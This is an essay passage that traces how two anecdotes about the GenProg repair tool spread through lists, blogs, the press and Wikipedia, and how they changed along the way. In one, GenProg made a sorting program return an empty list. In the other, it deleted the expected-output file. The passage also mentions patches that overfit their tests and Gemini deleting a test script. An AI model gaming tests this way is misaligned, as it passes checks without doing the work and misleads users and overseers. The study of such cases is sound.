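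One patch to a median program shows how this happened. The original program failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg, this time working from the KLEE tests, made the program return the third number in nearly every case where the first was larger than the second. Only one of the six tests had such an input, (2, 0, 1), for which the third number was the right answer. The patched program passed all six tests, but it returned 8 for (6, 2, 8), where the original had correctly returned 6.

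Students' final versions also failed some of the held-back tests, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between students and GenProg. Writing code that fits the visible tests too closely is thus a common result of working from tests, and can be explained without any unusual machine behaviour.

This study supports the two stories less than the audit does. Its tests compared the output with the exact answer, so a program that printed nothing would have failed them. The patches went wrong because the tests covered too few inputs. The sorting story instead involves a bad rule for judging the output, and the deleted-file story involves a bad test harness.

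A third study, *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) by Durieux, Martinez and others, tested GenProg's method, Kali's and another tool on 224 Java bugs that other researchers had collected. The team examined 42 of the resulting patches by hand and was sure that eight were correct. That figure combines three tools, so it is weak evidence about GenProg alone, but it shows that the gap between plausible and correct patches was not limited to one set of C programs.

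### Published patches and remembered ones

Qi and colleagues could correct the 2012 result because the GenProg group had published its patches, test scripts and virtual machines, but the two stories have no such archive. The audits make it likely that GenProg produced many patches of the kind Weimer describes, but they cannot establish that it produced the two in the stories. None of the faults the auditors describe involves a deleted reference file. The squaresLab page lists some sorting programs, but they belong to a 2013 study of how well software tolerates random edits.

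Researchers who test today's coding agents can often settle such questions. Gabor and colleagues, for example, established that Gemini's deletion of a test script had not affected its result. In the deleted-file story, the claim that the deletion produced the perfect scores rests on what Weimer and perhaps one or two colleagues remembered.

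## How lists, books, the press and Wikipedia retold the stories

The preprint of the survey by Lehman and colleagues appeared in March 2018, and by mid-April two writers were sharing its anecdotes with a wider audience. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, started a public list of examples that came to include both GenProg stories. Janelle Shane, a scientist who runs a humorous blog about AI, retold both in a post. Much of what people wrote later can be traced to Krakovna's list or Shane's post.

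Neither of them took part in the experiments, so their versions add no evidence about what GenProg did. But they and later writers changed the stories in ways that can mislead readers who start from a recent version.

### Two entries in the Krakovna list

*Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) announced the list and explained that examples of this behaviour were scattered across several older collections. Krakovna wanted a single comprehensive, up-to-date list for AI safety research, and she invited readers to submit more examples through a form. She included only behaviours that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Other posts on the forum LessWrong were still linking to hers in July 2026.

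A copy of the list *Specification Gaming Examples* stored online in April 2024 has 62 entries. Fourteen of them, including the two about GenProg, rely on the survey.

The sorting entry has one sentence and two quotations from Weimer's slide. In that sentence, GenProg is repairing a sorting program and makes it output an empty list, which the evaluation metric counts as sorted. This matches the slide and the survey.

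The deleted-file entry is more of a patchwork:

| Wording in the entry | Origin |
| --- | --- |
| GenProg, by name | Slides |
| "target output stored in text files" | Survey, almost word for word |
| Several files deleted | Survey |
| "output nothing" | Slides |
| "trusted-output.txt" | Slides |
| "learns to delete" | Neither |
| "Evaluation metric" and "Solution" as labels | Neither (Weimer has "Tests" and "GenProg's fix") |

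The entry therefore mentions several deleted files in its description and only one in its quotations. Readers can't tell that the description mostly follows a 2018 account and the quotations a 2013 one.

On the slides, Weimer's paraphrases come soon after a joke about a child in a bathtub. The list puts them in quotation marks after the new labels "Evaluation metric" and "Solution", where they look like text from a script or a log.

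Whoever wrote the list's entry almost certainly pasted the quotation from Weimer's slides. The only hyphens missing from its file names are the two that came at the end of a line on the slide. The slide's line about the tests breaks after the hyphen in "your-output.txt" and again after the hyphen in "trusted-output.txt", and the list has "youroutput.txt" and "trustedoutput.txt" there. In the line about the fix, "trusted-output.txt" is unbroken on the slide and keeps its hyphen in the list. Software that copies text from a PDF often drops a hyphen at the end of a line, which it treats as marking a split word.

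The list credits James Koppel as well as the survey for the deleted-file entry. He may have pointed out the slide, but the list does not record what each contributor supplied.

The list gives Weimer's talk as the original source of both stories and links to the slides, which contain them. This is an improvement on the survey, which cites texts that do not contain the stories. The list credits the survey in a separate column.

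Krakovna's post does not describe any procedure for checking the examples. One reader praised the list in a comment "insofar as it's accurate". The sources vary in quality, from papers in *Nature* to a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner. Some entries carry a warning, such as the note that a reappearing key in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* may be an intentional feature rather than a flaw. The GenProg entries have no such note, although the second one contradicts itself.

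### November 2018

The list reached the general press seven months after it started. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) appeared on 11 November, and Boing Boing's *A catalog of ingenious cheats developed by machine-learning systems* (2018) followed a day later. Kotaku Australia linked the new interest to Twitter, where Jim Crawford, developer of the *Frog Fractions* puzzle games, and other developers and journalists had shared the list.

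Boing Boing reprinted eight entries, including the deleted-file story but not the sorting story. Its text matches the 2024 copy of the list word for word, apart from an added full stop and a different style of quotation mark, and is missing the same two hyphens. The identical sentence before the quotations shows that the text came from the list. The missing hyphens alone would not prove this, because anyone who pasted from the same PDF could have lost them too. Boing Boing credits Krakovna and the blog Kottke, where its writer presumably found the list.

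The match also shows that the deleted-file entry had the same wording in November 2018 and April 2024. No equally early copy of the sorting entry has been found for comparison.

Other parts of the list changed in those years. In 2018, both Hackaday and Boing Boing picked out an image classifier that judged skin lesions more likely to be cancerous if the photograph included a ruler. That example is missing from the 2024 copy, so somebody must have removed it. The GenProg entries stayed, which suggests that Krakovna still considered them good examples of specification gaming, but doesn't show that anyone had checked the facts.

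Hackaday compares the systems on the list to a devious child who goes to bed as told but doesn't sleep. Weimer makes a very similar comparison, to a child who gets into the bathtub but doesn't wash, and the list links to his slides. But two writers could easily think of the same comparison, so the similarity is much weaker evidence of copying than a missing hyphen.

Hackaday also describes the list as a collection of "scholarly references", but not all of its sources are scholarly. One entry that Boing Boing reprinted describes an image classifier that worked out the labels from where files were stored on a hard drive, and the entry's original source is a comment on the discussion site Hacker News.

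Kotaku Australia made a mistake more relevant to GenProg. Its article said that each example includes "reinforcement learning agents hacking the reward function". In reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act from the rewards it receives. Krakovna had named this as one kind of specification gaming. GenProg belongs to another kind that Krakovna named, in which evolutionary algorithms game their fitness function.

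### Janelle Shane's versions

Shane published *When algorithms surprise us* on her blog, AI Weirdness, on 13 April 2018. She recommends the survey and its original references, then retells her favourite anecdotes in a few sentences each. She names neither GenProg nor any of the researchers.

In her sorting story, an algorithm meant to sort a list of numbers "learned to delete the list", so the list was no longer unsorted. In her deleted-file story, an algorithm meant to minimise the difference between its answers and the correct ones found where the correct answers were stored and deleted them. The word "numbers" and the idea of minimising a difference both appear in the survey but not on Weimer's slides, so the survey was clearly her source.

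Both stories are now about deletion. In the survey, the sorting program returned an empty list, which describes only the program's output. "Delete the list" suggests that the program destroyed the user's data. Shane groups the two stories under the heading "Destructive problem-solving", which fits the story of the deleted file much better than the story of the empty list.

Shane told the sorting story again in November 2019, in Gizmodo's *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil*, an interview about her new book. This time an AI "was told to eliminate sorting errors" and did so "by deleting the list entirely". The words "an AI" are in square brackets, so an editor supplied them, and she may have said something more specific.

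Details can shift when someone tells a story from memory. In the same interview, Shane mentions an evolved optical system with a lens 50 feet thick. The survey contains what seems to be the same anecdote, but gives the thickness as more than 20 metres (about 66 feet). That discrepancy hardly matters, but confusing an empty output with a deleted list is just as easy and changes the account of what the program did.

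The first chapter of Shane's *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019), the book she was promoting, includes the survey's anecdote about a tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents, but neither GenProg story. The chapter explains that she groups such programs with machine learning because she uses "AI" for any program that works out its own rules by trial and error. Her chart of these programs includes genetic algorithms, so GenProg might qualify as AI by that definition.

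### Wikipedia's footnotes

As of late 2026, Wikipedia's article on reward hacking tells the two stories one after the other. It names GenProg and correctly describes it as a bug-fixing program based on evolution, but several details lack support in the footnotes.

According to the article, GenProg "simply truncated the list" when it had to prevent sorting errors. The editors present this as an example from Shane's book and cite the Gizmodo interview. But in that interview, Shane does not attribute the example to her book or name GenProg, and she describes the list as deleted rather than truncated.

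Programmers use "truncate" for cutting a file to zero length, so the editor may have meant an empty list. Most readers, though, will imagine a list that lost only some of its items. A shortened list could also pass a test that checks only order, as long as the remaining items were in order, so even a careful reader would have no reason to doubt this version.

In the deleted-file story, the expected output is in a file "called 'trusted-output.txt'". The footnote cites the journal version of the survey, but its GenProg passage has no file names. The name must have come from Weimer's slides or the Krakovna list, perhaps through some other text. The hyphen doesn't show which, because the list kept it in one of the two places where it gives the name. An editor working from the list could have cited the survey because the list credits it, but this is a guess.

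Some of the article's other details match no earlier version. The editors write that GenProg deleted the file "globally", which may be shorthand for the perfect scores that other programs received. They also write that it did so "rather than continue to maintain the target program", but GenProg was looking for a patch and had no maintenance task.

The editors are more careful than Lehman and colleagues about how the stories ended. They write that people could patch such problems one at a time once the problems became evident, and omit the doubtful claim that the work resulted in properly debugged programs.

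The article has a similar mistake outside the GenProg passage. It dates Charles Ofria's experiment with digital organisms that played dead to 2011, while the Krakovna list dates the paper about it to 2001.

The article's opening sentence also defines reward hacking, or specification gaming, too narrowly, as something done by an AI "trained with reinforcement learning". That excludes GenProg, which the article then uses as an example, along with simulated creatures that evolved to fall over instead of walking. The rest of the sentence closely resembles the definition by Krakovna and colleagues, which has no such restriction. Their post begins with everyday cases, such as a student who copies homework answers instead of learning the material. Wikipedia's editors narrowed the term much as Kotaku Australia did, and a reader who relies on their definition will conclude that GenProg learned to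 delete the file through reinforcement learning.

### A first recorded case?

The recent benchmark paper by Gabor and colleagues retells the sorting story in two sentences. They cite Weimer's slides for the story and the 2012 article for GenProg, and refer readers to the Krakovna list for more examples. They correctly say that the program returned an empty list and that the check tested only whether the output was in order.

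They also write that Weimer "noticed" this behaviour, although his slide credits the test to MIT Lincoln Labs. Without any mention of the laboratory, a story that Weimer may have heard from someone else looks like his own observation, and a reader would naturally give it more weight than the slide supports.

Gabor and colleagues suggest that this was perhaps the first recorded instance of reward hacking in programming. GenProg's own history has earlier candidates, the 2009 patches that disabled POST requests in nullhttpd and comment handling in indent. Weimer and colleagues arguably staged the nullhttpd result, but they did not stage the one for indent. The Krakovna list includes an older case, from a 1984 article about Eurisko, a program that gained points by falsely listing itself as the author of valuable items, though it is debatable whether that counts as a programming setting.

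Whether the empty-list story is an example of reward hacking also depends on the definition. Gabor and colleagues have a separate category for "heuristic solutions", such as always returning 0 because 0 is usually correct, which they call misaligned but not blatant reward hacking. A program that always returns an empty list looks similar, except that its answer is wrong for every non-empty input. The deleted-file story, on the next slide, would have been a clearer precedent because it fits their category of modified testing procedures.

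### The changes side by side

The table compares these retellings with the two accounts that involved people from the GenProg project. A dash means the retelling leaves out that story.

| Retelling | GenProg named | Lincoln Labs named | What happened to the list | Files deleted | "Output nothing" kept | Assembly level kept | Source cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weimer, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Output always empty | One | Yes | Yes | None |
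| Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | Sorting story only | Yes | Output always empty | All | No | No | Printed abstract, 2010 paper |
| Krakovna list, 2024 copy | Yes | No | Output empty | Several in the description, one in the quotation | Yes | No | Slides, with credit to the survey |
| AI Weirdness, 2018 | No | No | Deleted | All the answers | No | No | Survey |
| Boing Boing, 2018 | Yes | – | – | As in the list | Yes | No | Krakovna list |
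| Gizmodo, 2019 | No | No | Deleted | – | – | – | None |
| Gabor and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | No | Output empty | – | – | – | Slides |
| Wikipedia, late 2026 | Yes | No | Truncated | One | No | No | Gizmodo interview, survey |

Some of the shortening is harmless, such as leaving out that several generations passed before the perfect scores appeared, or that someone inspected the programs by hand.

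Every later retelling of the sorting story in the table omits Lincoln Labs, though both accounts from the project name it. This omission is more serious because, without the name, a reader cannot tell that the experiment took place outside Weimer's group, or where to look for a report.

The survey's text already lacked the reference to assembly code, so Shane could not have restored it from there. The list's entry also omits the reference, although the slide it quotes has "binary / assembly repairs" just above the quoted lines.

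The later versions also omit the survey's most informative addition, the perfect scores for the other programs, unless Wikipedia's "globally" is a trace of it. They also leave out the survey's remark that the scores depended on how the test function was written. The omission of that remark confused at least one reader almost immediately. In MetaFilter's *(they first learned to manipulate time to make this possible)* (2018), a discussion of Shane's post, someone asked how the programs could even delete the answers and suspected bad programming. The suspicion was reasonable, since the deletion could earn a perfect score only if the test harness was at fault.

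Retellers also attributed intentions to the programs. The mildest example is the Krakovna list's use of "learns", a word researchers often apply loosely to evolved behaviour, although GenProg does not learn. Boing Boing calls it "almost impossible not to impute perverse motives" to some of the systems. Wikipedia's editors write of "misaligned strategies" and of a hack that "tricked" the test.

Shane's version goes further by adding that the algorithm found where the answers were stored. In the survey, a program deleted the files when it ran, and nothing suggests that it searched for them first. She heads the anecdote with a reference to the Kobayashi Maru, the unwinnable test in *Star Trek* that Captain Kirk beats by secretly reprogramming it, which makes the deletion look deliberate. But Shane repeatedly warns readers against this interpretation. In the book, she writes that AIs take sneaky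 shortcuts because "they just don't know any better".

The most common outright error is to say the algorithm's job was to sort a list rather than repair a sorting program, as both Shane's post and the paper by Gabor and colleagues do. According to the survey, the original program failed only sometimes, so the supposed repair turned a program that often worked into one that never did. Retellings that make the algorithm a bad sorter leave out the original program, and the warning against accepting a patch because it passes the tests is lost.

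The Krakovna list's one-sentence entry on sorting avoids this error. It includes the repair, the empty output and the weak test, adds no motive, and links to the slide. It leaves out Lincoln Labs, which is its one serious omission.
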